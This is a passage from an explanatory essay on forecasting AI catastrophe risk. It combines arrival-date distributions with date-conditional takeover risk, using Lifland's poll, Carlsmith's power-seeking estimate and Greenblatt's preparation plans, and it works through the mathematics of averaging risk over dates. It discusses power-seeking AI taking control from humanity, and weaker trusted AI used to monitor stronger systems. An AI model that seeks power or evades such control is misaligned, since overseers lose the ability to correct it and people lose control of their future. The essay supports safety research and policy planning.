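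Forethought also expects a later "takeoff" to be slower. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improvements are the fastest of these, and AI researchers are also likely to automate them first, so an early takeoff would probably come mainly from software improvements. More generally, if each gain in intelligence takes a lot of work, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

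The speed of takeoff matters because the most practical defenses use weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. The weaker systems can monitor the stronger ones, help train them, and find security holes before the stronger ones do. These methods work less well if each new system is far more capable than the last. A fast takeoff also gives people less time to react.

If AI arrives late because progress is hard, that difficulty also makes takeoff slower, but a deliberate delay might not bring the same benefit. This distinction doesn't matter for c(t), because a conditional probability should include everything we can infer about the world from the arrival date.

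### Why it might not be

Forethought thinks the most convincing argument on the other side is that current AI may be unusually safe. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to act on those values. An AI trained only to win strategy games such as StarCraft would be much harder to align. AI that arrives within a few years will probably be a language model or something close to it, but AI that arrives in 2045 might work quite differently.

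Forethought still thinks overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. But a change in how AI is built would remove this advantage and some of the benefit of researchers' earlier work, since McAleese points out that experiments on the wrong kind of AI may not help to align the right kind. The risk schedule could therefore fall for a decade or two and then jump, which neither formula allows.

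Cheaper hardware could also make late arrival more dangerous. If chips keep improving while AI development is stalled, a later breakthrough could immediately run on a huge stock of computing power, and AI would advance suddenly instead of gradually. McAleese and Bostrom both discuss this possibility. Bostrom suggests that, in a more extreme case, dangerous models could eventually run on consumer devices, where governments could not control them. He presents these as ways a pause could backfire, but hardware would also be cheaper if AI arrived late for any other reason.

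Later AI might also come from less careful developers. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause would move the work to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. Forethought thinks the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead in 2045, and that the present AI safety community would have less influence over the leading projects than it has now. Forethought discusses this loss of influence in the context of improving the future if there is no takeover, but it also applies to takeover, because a safety technique only helps if the developer adopts it. McAleese says a war could also increase the risk from AI.

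The case that risk falls with later arrival is fairly strong when comparing 2028 with 2035. The methods and the leading companies are unlikely to change completely in the next few years, and seven more years of research would add a lot to a young field. The case is much weaker when comparing 2045 with 2060, where the change in risk depends on what kind of AI people are building and who is building it.

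### Preparation and the calendar

Each reason to expect lower risk from a later arrival depends on people using the extra time. If research stopped and governments lost interest, none of these reasons would make a later arrival safer.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the probability of AI takeover under five levels of safety effort. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation keeps takeoff slow and gives researchers about ten years for extensive safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time, and under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does the work with little support from management. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimates range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

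Greenblatt had also answered Lifland's poll, estimating a 73% risk if AI arrived before 2025 and a 28% risk if it arrived after 2060. He gave the two sets of estimates three years apart, and the later set covers only takeover. Even so, the risk differs more between the best and worst preparation (68 percentage points) than between the earliest and latest arrival dates (45 points).

Kokotajlo's estimates show a similar pattern. In the 2022 poll he gave a 75% risk for arrival in the 2030s and 50% for arrival between 2040 and 2060. He has since helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group also calls it "Plan A", though it is separate from Greenblatt's. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo puts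 the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at roughly 15%, far below the 50% he gave in 2022 without assuming such a plan. The group thinks something like the plan has only a 5–20% chance of happening.

If preparation is what matters, c(t) is an average over the possible levels of preparation, much like the average over possible paces of a long transition. Suppose only Greenblatt's best and worst cases are possible, and the best has a 10% chance if AI arrives in 2028 and 40% if it arrives in 2045. Then c(2028) is about 68% and c(2045) about 48%. The schedule falls by 20 percentage points even though the risk at each level of preparation stays the same.

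An old schedule can therefore go out of date even if the expected arrival date hasn't changed. McAleese's line gives a 46% risk for arrival in 2026, assuming average safety progress in the four years since 2022. A forecaster today can look at what researchers and governments did in that time, and should lower the risk for every remaining date if they did more than McAleese expected, or raise it if they did less.

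### Are such probabilities reliable?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires in similar houses, but there is no comparable reference class of past civilizations that built AI capable of taking over. There is also no well-tested theory from which to calculate the probability, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Splitting the probability by arrival date makes this problem worse because it requires several unsupported estimates instead of one.

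The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence for their view. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend several months debating and revising their predictions. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert put a 3% chance on AI causing human extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, so the two groups still differed by a factor of about eight after the debate.

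A follow-up survey asked some of them to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about nine to six, so the groups disagreed mostly about how dangerous AGI would be and only a little about whether it would arrive. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 narrowed the gap further, to 7% against 3%. The superforecasters apparently thought that if AGI caused extinction, it would probably take a long time.

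Neither group is clearly better at this kind of question. Superforecasters have a good record, but mainly on short-term political and economic events, and Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did. Since nobody could check the real answers to questions about the distant future, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who predicted this best gave lower estimates of the risk. But as Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, which may have helped them guess one another's answers.

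A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions require some estimate, even a bad one. A government that spends nothing on preparation acts as though the risk were negligible, even if no one writes down a number. This is true, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds against anyone who treats 65% for the 2030s as a measurement.

The slope is easier to support with evidence than the level, because people can check some of the claims behind it. They can count safety researchers, test whether alignment methods that work on one generation of AI still work on the next, and measure whether AI progress is speeding up. These checks could show whether the world is becoming better prepared, and how fast, but they wouldn't reveal the probability of catastrophe in 2035.

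### What the slope is good for

A forecaster who trusts the ratios between the risks at different dates, but doesn't know their overall level, can't calculate the total risk but can still calculate each date's share of it. This is because multiplying every risk by the same number multiplies both each date's contribution and the total by that number. In the three-date example at the start, arrival in 2030 accounted for 63% of a total risk of 19%. If all the risks were a tenth as large, at 4%, 2% and 0.8%, the total would be 1.9% and the share would still be 63%.

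The differences in percentage points are also enough to work out how moving probability from one arrival date to another changes the overall risk. In that example, the risks for 2030 and 2060 differ by 32 points, so the effect of moving probability between those dates would be the same if the risks were 50% and 18% instead of 40% and 8%.

Ratios are easier than percentage-point differences to apply to people who think the risk is low, since a risk of 1% cannot fall by 32 points. Among the 39 accounts in Lifland's poll that answered both questions, the median respondent put the risk if AI arrived after 2060 at 44% of the risk if it arrived in 2025–2030. But seven of them had put the 2025–2030 risk below 20%, and their median ratio was about two-thirds. Seven respondents are too few for a firm conclusion, but a skeptic who used the whole group's ratio might be assuming a steeper decline than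 other skeptics expect.

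## Carrying out the sum

Turning a risk schedule into a total also requires the probability of arrival in each window. Lifland gave his own probabilities in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), the post that opened his poll, so his figures can serve as a worked example.

### Two schedules with the same total

The table multiplies each of Lifland's arrival weights by his risk for that window, then repeats the calculation with the poll's median risks in place of his. Contributions are in percentage points.

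| Arrival window | Lifland's weight | Lifland's risk | Contribution | Median risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 | 74.5% | 5.96 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 | 65% | 18.20 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 | 46% | 11.50 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10 | 34% | 12.92 |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45 | | 49.45 |

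The match between 50.45% and Lifland's starting guess isn't independent support for the guess, because he chose the five risks with it in mind.

The two totals are only one point apart, although Lifland's risks fall by 20 points from the earliest window to the latest and the medians fall by 53. The median respondent saw more danger than Lifland did in arrival before 2040, which adds 4.2 points to the total, and less in arrival after 2040, which subtracts 5.2. These differences nearly cancel with Lifland's weights. Two people can therefore report the same total risk while disagreeing sharply about how much the arrival date matters. Their totals would diverge if they both came to expect AI sooner.

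The column of medians doesn't describe any particular respondent. Applying Lifland's weights to each of the 33 accounts that answered all five questions gives totals from 2% to 71%, with the middle half between 32% and 61%. The median of these totals is 50.45%, which happens to be Lifland's own. (The respondents presumably had their own views about timelines, so these are not the totals they would have given.)

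Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), a question opened in October of that year, uses almost the same windows but has a lower schedule of risks: 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%. With Lifland's weights, these figures give a total of about 22%, less than half of either of the other two totals. The last Metaculus window ends in 2099, so this calculation assumes that the 15% also applies to any later arrival.

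### What the last window hides

Lifland's largest weight is on "after 2060", which covers both 2061 and 2500. His five weights add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to AGI never arriving. But the risk he gave for this window was conditional on AGI arriving, so it shouldn't apply to futures without AGI.

If 10 of the 38 points belong to "never", the last window contributes 0.28 × 45, or 12.6 points, and Lifland's total falls by 4.5 points to 45.95%. The same correction lowers the total for the medians by 3.4 points to 46.05%, slightly above Lifland's.

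The size of the correction is the weight moved to "never" times the risk in the last window. It therefore matters most for forecasters who think AI will still be dangerous if it arrives very late. (This again treats the risk without arrival as zero.)

The risk for a wide window should be an average over the dates inside it, weighted by how likely each date is. The poll's medians fall by about 1.3 points for each year that arrival is later, so if 65% is the right risk for 2035, a forecaster who expects arrivals in the 2030s to come in 2033 on average should use 67.6% for the decade. The decade's weight is 28%, so the change adds only 0.7 points to the total.

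The error can be much larger in a window with no end date. A forecaster might think the risk is 45% for arrival between 2060 and 2100 but 15% for any later arrival, and consider the two periods equally likely. The average risk is then 30%, so the last window contributes 11.4 points. If they answered with the 2060s in mind, they would say 45% and get 17.1 points. Splitting the last window at 2100 would avoid this error.

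### From a table to a formula

Narrower windows make the sum more precise. If the windows shrink until AI can arrive at any moment, the sum becomes an integral:

R = ∫ f(t)c(t) dt

Here t is the number of years from now, and f(t) is a probability density, or probability per year. A density of 0.05 throughout 2035 means a 5% chance that AI arrives in that year. The integral covers all future dates. The possibility that AI never arrives adds nothing to the total if the risk without arrival is zero.

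In general a computer has to evaluate this integral, but a simple formula exists for one useful case. Suppose AI arrives at a constant hazard h. The probability that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht), and multiplying this by the hazard gives the density:

f(t) = he^(−ht)

Suppose also that the risk starts at c₀ and falls exponentially at a rate λ, as in Bostrom's curve:

c(t) = c₀e^(−λt)

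Multiplying the two and collecting the exponents gives

R = c₀h ∫ e^(−(h+λ)t) dt

The integral of e^(−at) from zero to infinity is 1/a, so

R = c₀h / (h + λ)

If the initial risk is 50%, the arrival hazard is 7% a year, and the risk falls at 5% a year, the total risk is 0.50 × 0.07/0.12, or 29.2%.

The fraction h/(h + λ) is also the probability that AI arrives before researchers solve the alignment problem, if the solution comes with a constant hazard λ. With the numbers above, this probability is 0.07/0.12, or 58%. If the risk stays at c₀ until the solution and is zero afterwards, AI causes a catastrophe in half of the cases where it arrives first, which again gives 29.2%. A forecaster can therefore use the formula whether safety improves a little each year or all at once, provided that the average risk at each date is the same.

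The total depends on h and λ only through their ratio. If AI tools doubled the speed of both AI development and safety research, AI would arrive sooner but the total would still be 29.2%. Doubling h alone raises it to 36.8%, and doubling λ alone lowers it to 20.6%. The effect of AI that automates research on total risk therefore depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

### Other arrival distributions

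A constant hazard is a crude description of forecasts like Ord's, in which the hazard rises and then falls. It also makes very long waits too unlikely. If the median is 30 years, a constant hazard gives about a one in a thousand chance of waiting more than 300 years. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on how quickly philanthropists should spend their money, argues that someone with that median might still find 300 years plausible. The essay therefore uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

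If the risk falls exponentially, part of the formula survives for any arrival distribution. Let T be the uncertain waiting time. The total is then

R = c₀ × the average of e^(−λT)

Mathematicians call this average the Laplace transform of the distribution, evaluated at λ. It equals the expected value today of a bond that pays one dollar on the day AI arrives, or nothing if AI never arrives, when the interest rate is λ. If AI arrives in T years, the bond is worth e^(−λT) dollars today, and averaging this value over all possible arrival dates gives the Laplace transform. In the example above, the bond is worth 58 cents, and multiplying 0.58 by the initial risk of 50% gives the total risk.

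With Ord's forecast and the same risk curve as before, the bond is worth 45 to 47 cents, depending on how one spreads the probability between the dates he gives, and the total risk is about 23%. A constant hazard with the same 12-year median gives a total risk of 26.8%. This is higher because a constant hazard puts 16% of the probability on the first three years, when the risk is highest, compared with Ord's 10%, and puts much less than Ord does on the distant future, when the risk is lowest.

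Ord's total barely depends on how he divides the 10% probability he gives to AI arriving more than a century from now or never. By then the exponential curve has reduced the risk from 50% to below 0.4%, so those futures contribute less than 0.04 percentage points. In Lifland's calculation, moving ten points to "never" changed the total by 4.5 points. The probability that AI never arrives therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects risk to level off than to one who expects it to fall toward zero.

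### Cutting the sum at a horizon

Many published estimates cover only catastrophes before some date. A total comparable to one of them includes only arrivals up to that date. Stopping Lifland's sum at 2060 removes the last row and leaves 33.35%. With the same cutoff, the poll's medians give a higher total, 36.53%, although they gave the lower one when the sum covered all dates.

In the constant-hazard example, stopping the sum after T years multiplies the total by 1 − e^(−(h+λ)T). The risk from arrivals in the next ten years is 20.4%, or 70% of the full 29.2%. Stopping in 2070, 44 years from now, gives 29.0%.

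*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gives a well-known estimate of the risk by a fixed date. The estimate concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six claims, assuming the earlier ones are true.

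| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
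| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% in the top row is the probability of arrival by 2070. The other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%, which is the average risk given arrival by then. Carlsmith pointed out that using a later horizon or assuming that the systems arrive would raise the 5%.

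The 7.9% is still not quite the c(t) that the sum requires. All six claims have to come true by 2070, so if AI arrived in 2068, only a catastrophe in its first two years would count. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six claims.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, and most of the 2026 forecasts described earlier put arrival well before 2070. Carlsmith also called the original figure unstable. Low and high values for the six claims gave results from about 1% to 40%.

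Separating arrival from risk shows why Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates were so far apart. Lifland gave a 62% probability of arrival by 2060, close to Carlsmith's 65% by 2070. But his average risk given arrival by 2060 was about 54%, almost seven times Carlsmith's 7.9%. Timelines explain hardly any of the gap between their estimates, and part of it comes from the narrower range of catastrophes that Carlsmith considered.

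### If another catastrophe comes first

AI cannot destroy a civilization that a pandemic has already destroyed. Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks, and they face it when a patient might die of a heart attack before dying of cancer. They use the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability that the event of interest happens by a given time and no competing event happens before it. A common mistake is to treat patients who died of something else as though they could still have the event of interest. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, the resulting estimate describes an ideal world in which the other events don't exist.

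For AI, the correction is to multiply each term by S(t), the probability that no other existential catastrophe has happened by date t:

R = Σ f(t)S(t)c(t)

If other catastrophes have a constant hazard b, the closed form becomes c₀h / (h + λ + b).

McAleese collects estimates from Ord's *The Precipice* that give a rough value for b. The estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones, which together come to about 8%. Nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar dangers add only about 0.003% a year. The combined hazard is roughly 0.09% a year, and including it lowers the total in the example from 29.2% to 29.0%.

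The correction is slightly larger for late arrivals. If AGI that arrives after 2060 typically arrives around 2100, there is a 6% or 7% chance that something else has ended civilization by then. This lowers Lifland's total by about one percentage point. Anyone who wants only a rough figure for AI risk can ignore other dangers, unless they are far greater than Ord thinks.

Competing risks matter much more for an individual. In Bostrom's timing model, a typical person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before superintelligence, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life. If b is 2.5% in the example and the catastrophe kills everyone, that person has a 24% chance of being killed by AI. This is lower than humanity's 29.2% because the person has a 26% chance of dying of something else before AI arrives.

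Whether the correction is needed depends on what the arrival forecast already includes. Alexander's forecast assumes no catastrophe such as a nuclear war, so his probabilities need the factor S(t). But a forecaster who estimates when AI will arrive, without that assumption, should already have put futures that end before AI arrives under "never". Multiplying by S(t) would then count those other catastrophes twice. A disaster that humanity survives calls for changing f(t) or c(t) instead, because it could delay AI or make its developers less careful.

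### Combining several people's estimates

People who disagree about arrival dates often disagree about risk too. Suppose people who hold View A expect AI early and think it very dangerous, while those who hold View B expect it late and are much less worried. Both groups are certain that AI will arrive eventually. The contributions and totals are again in percentage points.

| | View A | View B | Average |
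|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk if early | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Risk if late | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Contribution of early arrival | 56 | 4 | 30 |
| Contribution of late arrival | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Total risk | 66 | 8 | 37 |

Someone who trusts the two views equally should put total risk at 37%, the average of the two totals. Averaging the timelines and the risks separately before doing the sum understates the risk slightly. It gives 0.50 × 45 for early arrival and 0.50 × 27.5 for late arrival, or 22.5 + 13.75 = 36.25%.

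The shortcut assigns 22.5 points to early arrival instead of 30, and 13.75 to late arrival instead of 7. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but they matter to anyone dividing a budget between preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI. Early arrival accounts for 81% of the risk in the correct calculation and only 62% in the shortcut.

Averaging the two schedules fails because the arrival date is evidence about which view is right. View A gives early arrival four times the probability that View B does, so if AI arrives early, View A should get 80% of the weight. The risk given early arrival is then 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 20, or 60%, instead of the simple average of 45%. If AI arrives late, View B should get 80% of the weight and the risk is 14% instead of 27.5%, so the combined schedule is much steeper than the simple average.

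The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. For early arrival the covariance is +7.5 points, because the view with the higher probability also has the higher risk. For late arrival it is −6.75 points.

The errors need not cancel if AI might never arrive. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that AI ever arrives and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 10% and 2%. Their overall risks are 45% and 0.2%, which average 22.6%. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% × 26%, or 13%. This shortcut misses over two-fifths of the risk because the "never" outcome contributes no risk, so there is no second error to offset the first.

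The same problem affects simulations that draw each input at random. Carlsmith tried sampling from a range of probabilities for each of the six claims and found that this narrowed the range of results but missed some of the correlations between the claims. If a person who is pessimistic about one claim tends to be pessimistic about the rest, independent draws will produce too few very high and very low totals.

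The safest method is to do the whole sum for each person and then average the contributions for each window. This requires surveying the same people about both timelines and risk. Lifland polled people only about risk, so the 49.45% total combines his timelines with their risk estimates. If the respondents who expected AI soonest were also the most worried, as Kokotajlo was, that calculation understates how important the group thought early arrival was.

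### Limits that hold for any timeline

If AI is certain to arrive, R is a weighted average of the date-conditional risks, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them, whatever the arrival forecast. Under Lifland's schedule these limits are 45% and 65%, though the upper limit drops to 60% now that 2025 has passed without AGI. R lies between 34% and 74.5% under the poll's medians, and between 15% and 50% under the Metaculus figures.

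If AI might never arrive, and there is no risk in that case, both limits are multiplied by the probability that it does arrive. With a 10% chance of "never", Lifland's limits become 40.5% and 54%.

A disagreement about timelines can change the total by at most the distance between the limits. If two people accept Lifland's risks and agree that AI will arrive, their totals cannot differ by more than 15 points, even if one expects AI next year and the other expects it in 2200. If they accepted the poll's medians instead, their totals could differ by about 40 points.

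Even a rough forecast narrows these limits considerably. Suppose someone accepts the medians and says only that AI has a 37% chance of arriving before 2040 and will otherwise arrive later. The total is lowest, at 45.5%, if the 37% falls entirely in the 2030s and the remaining 63% after 2060. It is highest, at 56.5%, if the 37% falls entirely before 2030 and the 63% between 2040 and 2060. The possible range is then 11 points wide, down from 40.

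## What goes wrong when a single date replaces the distribution

Many people take a timeline forecast to be a single date. Someone who hears "2038" might use only the risk estimated for a 2038 arrival, instead of averaging the risk over all possible arrival years, weighted by their probability. The result can be much too low, much too high or, by luck, about right.

Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving in three years, a 50% chance in 12 years and a 25% chance in 50 years. The median is 12 years and the mean is 19.25. The table applies two invented risk schedules to these dates. In the halving schedule, the risk is 60% if AI arrives now and halves with every ten years of delay. In the threshold schedule, the risk is 80% if AI arrives within ten years and 10% if it arrives later, as might happen if researchers needed ten more years to find a reliable alignment method. Contributions are in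 percentage points.

| Arrival | Probability | Risk (halving) | Contribution | Risk (threshold) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 25% | 48.7% | 12.18 | 80% | 20.00 |
| In 12 years | 50% | 26.1% | 13.06 | 10% | 5.00 |
| In 50 years | 25% | 1.9% | 0.47 | 10% | 2.50 |
| Total | 100% | | 25.71 | | 27.50 |

Under the halving schedule, the risk at the mean date is 15.8%, which understates the total risk of 25.7% by almost two-fifths. The risk at the median date, 12 years, is 26.1%. This is very close to the total, but only by luck. Compared with certain arrival in 12 years, the chance of arrival in three years adds 5.7 points and the chance of arrival in 50 years subtracts 6.1. If the early date had a 40% chance and the late one 10%, the total would be 32.7%. With those two probabilities swapped, it would be 18.7%, although the median date would be 12 years in both cases.

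Under the threshold schedule, the mean and median arrival dates both fall after the ten-year mark, so using either as the single date gives a risk of 10% instead of the 27.5% found by integrating over the whole distribution.

When risk falls with later arrival, the risk at the median date is the median risk across possible futures. Total risk is the average across those futures, and a minority of very dangerous ones can raise it far above the median. Under the threshold schedule, three futures in four carry a 10% risk and the fourth carries 80%, so the median risk is 10% but the total risk is 27.5%.

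### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality describes the error from using the mean date. *Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) gives its informal name, "the fallacy of the average", and the example of an animal whose body is at 21°C for half the day and 31°C for the other half. The animal's average temperature is 26°C, but its average metabolic rate is lower than it would be at a constant 26°C, because warming from 26°C to 31°C raises the rate by less than cooling from 26°C to 21°C lowers it.

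If a falling risk curve flattens out, as the halving schedule does, the average risk over all arrival dates is higher than the risk at the mean date. This is because the curve lies above a straight line that touches it at the mean date. The line's average over all arrival dates equals its value at the mean date, since the dates before and after the mean balance out. If the curve gets steeper as it falls, it lies below the line, so the risk at the mean date overstates the average risk.

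Risk could fall slowly at first and then faster if safety research began slowly and sped up as the field grew. If the risk after t years is 60% × (1 − (t/50)²), it stays above 57% for the first decade and reaches zero after 50 years. The three arrival dates then have risks of 59.8%, 56.5% and 0%, which give a total risk of 43.2% when weighted by their probabilities. Using only the mean date gives 51.1%, and using only the median date gives 56.5%.

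The threshold schedule is flat, then drops, then is flat again, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine the direction of the error. The direction depends on whether the mean date falls before or after the drop. If the probabilities of the three dates were 60%, 35% and 5%, the mean would be 8.5 years, and using that date would give a risk of 80% when the total risk is 52%.

### The size of the error

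A standard approximation corrects the risk at the mean date:

R ≈ c(μ) + ½c''(μ)σ²

Here μ is the mean date and σ² is the variance, the average squared distance of the arrival dates from the mean. The second derivative, c''(μ), measures how quickly the slope of the risk curve changes at the mean date. It is positive if a falling curve is flattening out and negative if the curve is getting steeper.

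The variance in the example is about 329 (a standard deviation of 18 years). Under the halving schedule, c''(μ) is about 0.076 percentage points per year squared, so the correction adds 12.5 points and raises the estimate from 15.8% to 28.3%, which is much closer to 25.7%. For the steepening curve, the correction of −7.9 points gives exactly the right total because the curve is quadratic.

As Denny warns, the approximation can be badly wrong if the quantity being averaged varies over a wide range, as forecasts of AI arrival usually do. The formula fails completely when the schedule has a threshold. The threshold schedule is flat at 19.25 years, so c''(μ) is zero and the "corrected" estimate is still 10%.

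A long tail causes a separate problem, because the mean date and the variance both depend heavily on late dates that add almost nothing to the risk. If the last date in the example moves from 50 to 100 years, the formula gives 31.6% under the halving schedule, and at 300 years it gives 8.1%, but the true total stays at about 25%. For a forecast like Ord's, which puts 10% on arrival after more than a century or never, nobody can calculate the mean without inventing dates for the tail.

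Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, give limits on the error instead of an approximation. They define

h(t) = (c(t) − c(μ)) / (t − μ)² − c'(μ) / (t − μ)

where c'(μ) is the slope of the curve at the mean date. The difference between the total and c(μ) must lie between the variance times the smallest value of h and the variance times the largest. For the halving schedule with arrival between three and 50 years away, the difference must be between 6.9 and 18.8 points. The actual difference is 9.9. The method needs a smooth curve, so it can't handle a sudden threshold. If the distribution has no last date, the lower limit for the halving schedule falls to zero, which is no better than Jensen's original result.

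Liao and Berg also tighten their limits by dividing the range into parts, and the same idea improves on using a single date. In the example, AI has a 75% chance of arriving within 12 years, and the average date for those arrivals is nine years. Under the halving schedule, using nine years with 75% probability and 50 years with 25% gives a total risk of 24.6%, which removes almost nine-tenths of the single-date error. Under the threshold schedule, splitting the dates at ten years gives exactly the right answer.

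Denny recommends averaging the curve directly, by drawing random values from the distribution and calculating the result for each, and suggests that somewhat more than 30 draws are enough. That is too few for the threshold schedule, where the total from 30 draws would typically be off by five or six points. A computer can run thousands of draws in no noticeable time, and for a short table of dates, calculating the exact sum is even easier.

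### When the mean date works

If the risk schedule is a straight line, using the mean arrival date gives the same risk as averaging over the full distribution, however wide the distribution is. When the risk for arrival date T is a − bT, the average risk is a − bE[T], where E[T] is the mean arrival date.

McAleese's line, for instance, stands at 46% in 2026 and falls by one point a year. With arrival in three, 12 or 40 years, and the same probabilities as before, the total is 29.25%. The mean date is 16.75 years away, and the risk then is also 29.25%. (The median date gives 34%, so the exception applies only to the mean.)

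The exception ends where the line reaches zero, because risk can't become negative. McAleese's line reaches zero in 46 years. If the last date is 50 years away, the total is 27.75% and the mean date gives 26.75%, a small error. If the last date is 100 years away, the total is still 27.75%, but the mean date gives only 14.25%. Stopping at zero turns the straight line into a curve that flattens out, and a long tail of dates extends far into the flat part.

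Even if risk changes linearly with the arrival date, a forecaster who thinks AI may never arrive has to multiply the risk at the mean date by the probability of arrival, and a single date omits that probability.

A forecaster could try to pick the date whose risk equals the total. For the same three-date forecast, that date is 12.2 years away under the halving schedule and 26.4 years away under the steepening curve. Under the threshold schedule, no date has a risk equal to the total of 27.5%. The matching date therefore depends on the schedule, and the forecaster has to calculate the total before finding it.

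### One median, many totals

Under the threshold schedule, total risk depends only on p, the probability that AI arrives within ten years:

R = 10% + 70% × p

The total is 17% when p is 10% and 38% when p is 40%. The median can be 12 years in both cases, since it requires only that less than half of the probability come before it. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the median and the whole risk schedule and still have totals more than 20 percentage points apart.

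Smoother schedules produce smaller errors. With Ord's forecast and the exponential curve that starts at 50% and falls at 5% a year, the median date gives a risk of 27.4%, a few points above the total of about 23% from the full distribution.

With Lifland's arrival weights, the median falls in the 2040–2060 window and does fairly well on the same check. Lifland's risk for that window is 50%, almost equal to his total of 50.45%. The poll's median respondents gave 46%, against a total of 49.45%. With the Metaculus schedule, the window's risk is 16% and the total is 22%, because that schedule drops steeply before 2040 and then levels off. The median date is a reasonable shortcut for someone who thinks the risk changes gradually, but a poor one for someone who expects it to be far higher in the next few years than later, since the early tail may then account for much of the total.

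### How people hear a single date

In his Forethought essay, Ord objects to single dates even when nobody is calculating risk. Kokotajlo's median was four years away when Ord wrote, and Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "4 years" as roughly three to five years. That range is far narrower than Kokotajlo's forecast.

Ord also worries that academics may intend a named year as a median while the public treats it as a deadline. If the year passes without the event, people may write off the forecaster, or everyone with similar concerns. Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, because many news outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains of substantial errors in later coverage, including a Guardian article.

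A scenario can get the year wrong without being far off. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events are moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 30 months after its start would take 33 to 43 months, long enough to miss 2027.

How much a missed date should count against a forecaster depends on how probable the forecaster said it was. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, expects events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027. It also considers how likely Anthropic thought the prediction was, since only some of the company's statements suggest more than 50%. A miss would be much stronger evidence against a forecaster who had said 95% than against one who had said 55%.

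### Planning for one date

In Kokotajlo's forecast, the next American presidential term is the likeliest time for arrival, at 35%, but the current term has 28% and all later terms have 37% between them. Ord points out that it would be a mistake to plan only for the next term. Such a plan would be wrong 65% of the time. It would leave no protection against earlier arrival and take no advantage of the extra time if AI came later. (These figures are from March 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier soon afterwards, so the current term's share has probably grown.)

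In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compared governments preparing for AGI to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start on the earthworks, in case there is time to finish them. Choosing whichever expert's date is most convenient would be irresponsible, even though each date is credible.

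A distribution is also better for evaluating long projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone planning around 2028 would abandon the book, and planning around 2038 would mean ignoring the danger of finishing too late.

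Ord doesn't conclude that each person must prepare for every date. Individuals can specialize, provided that the wider community covers the whole range.

### The case for still quoting a date

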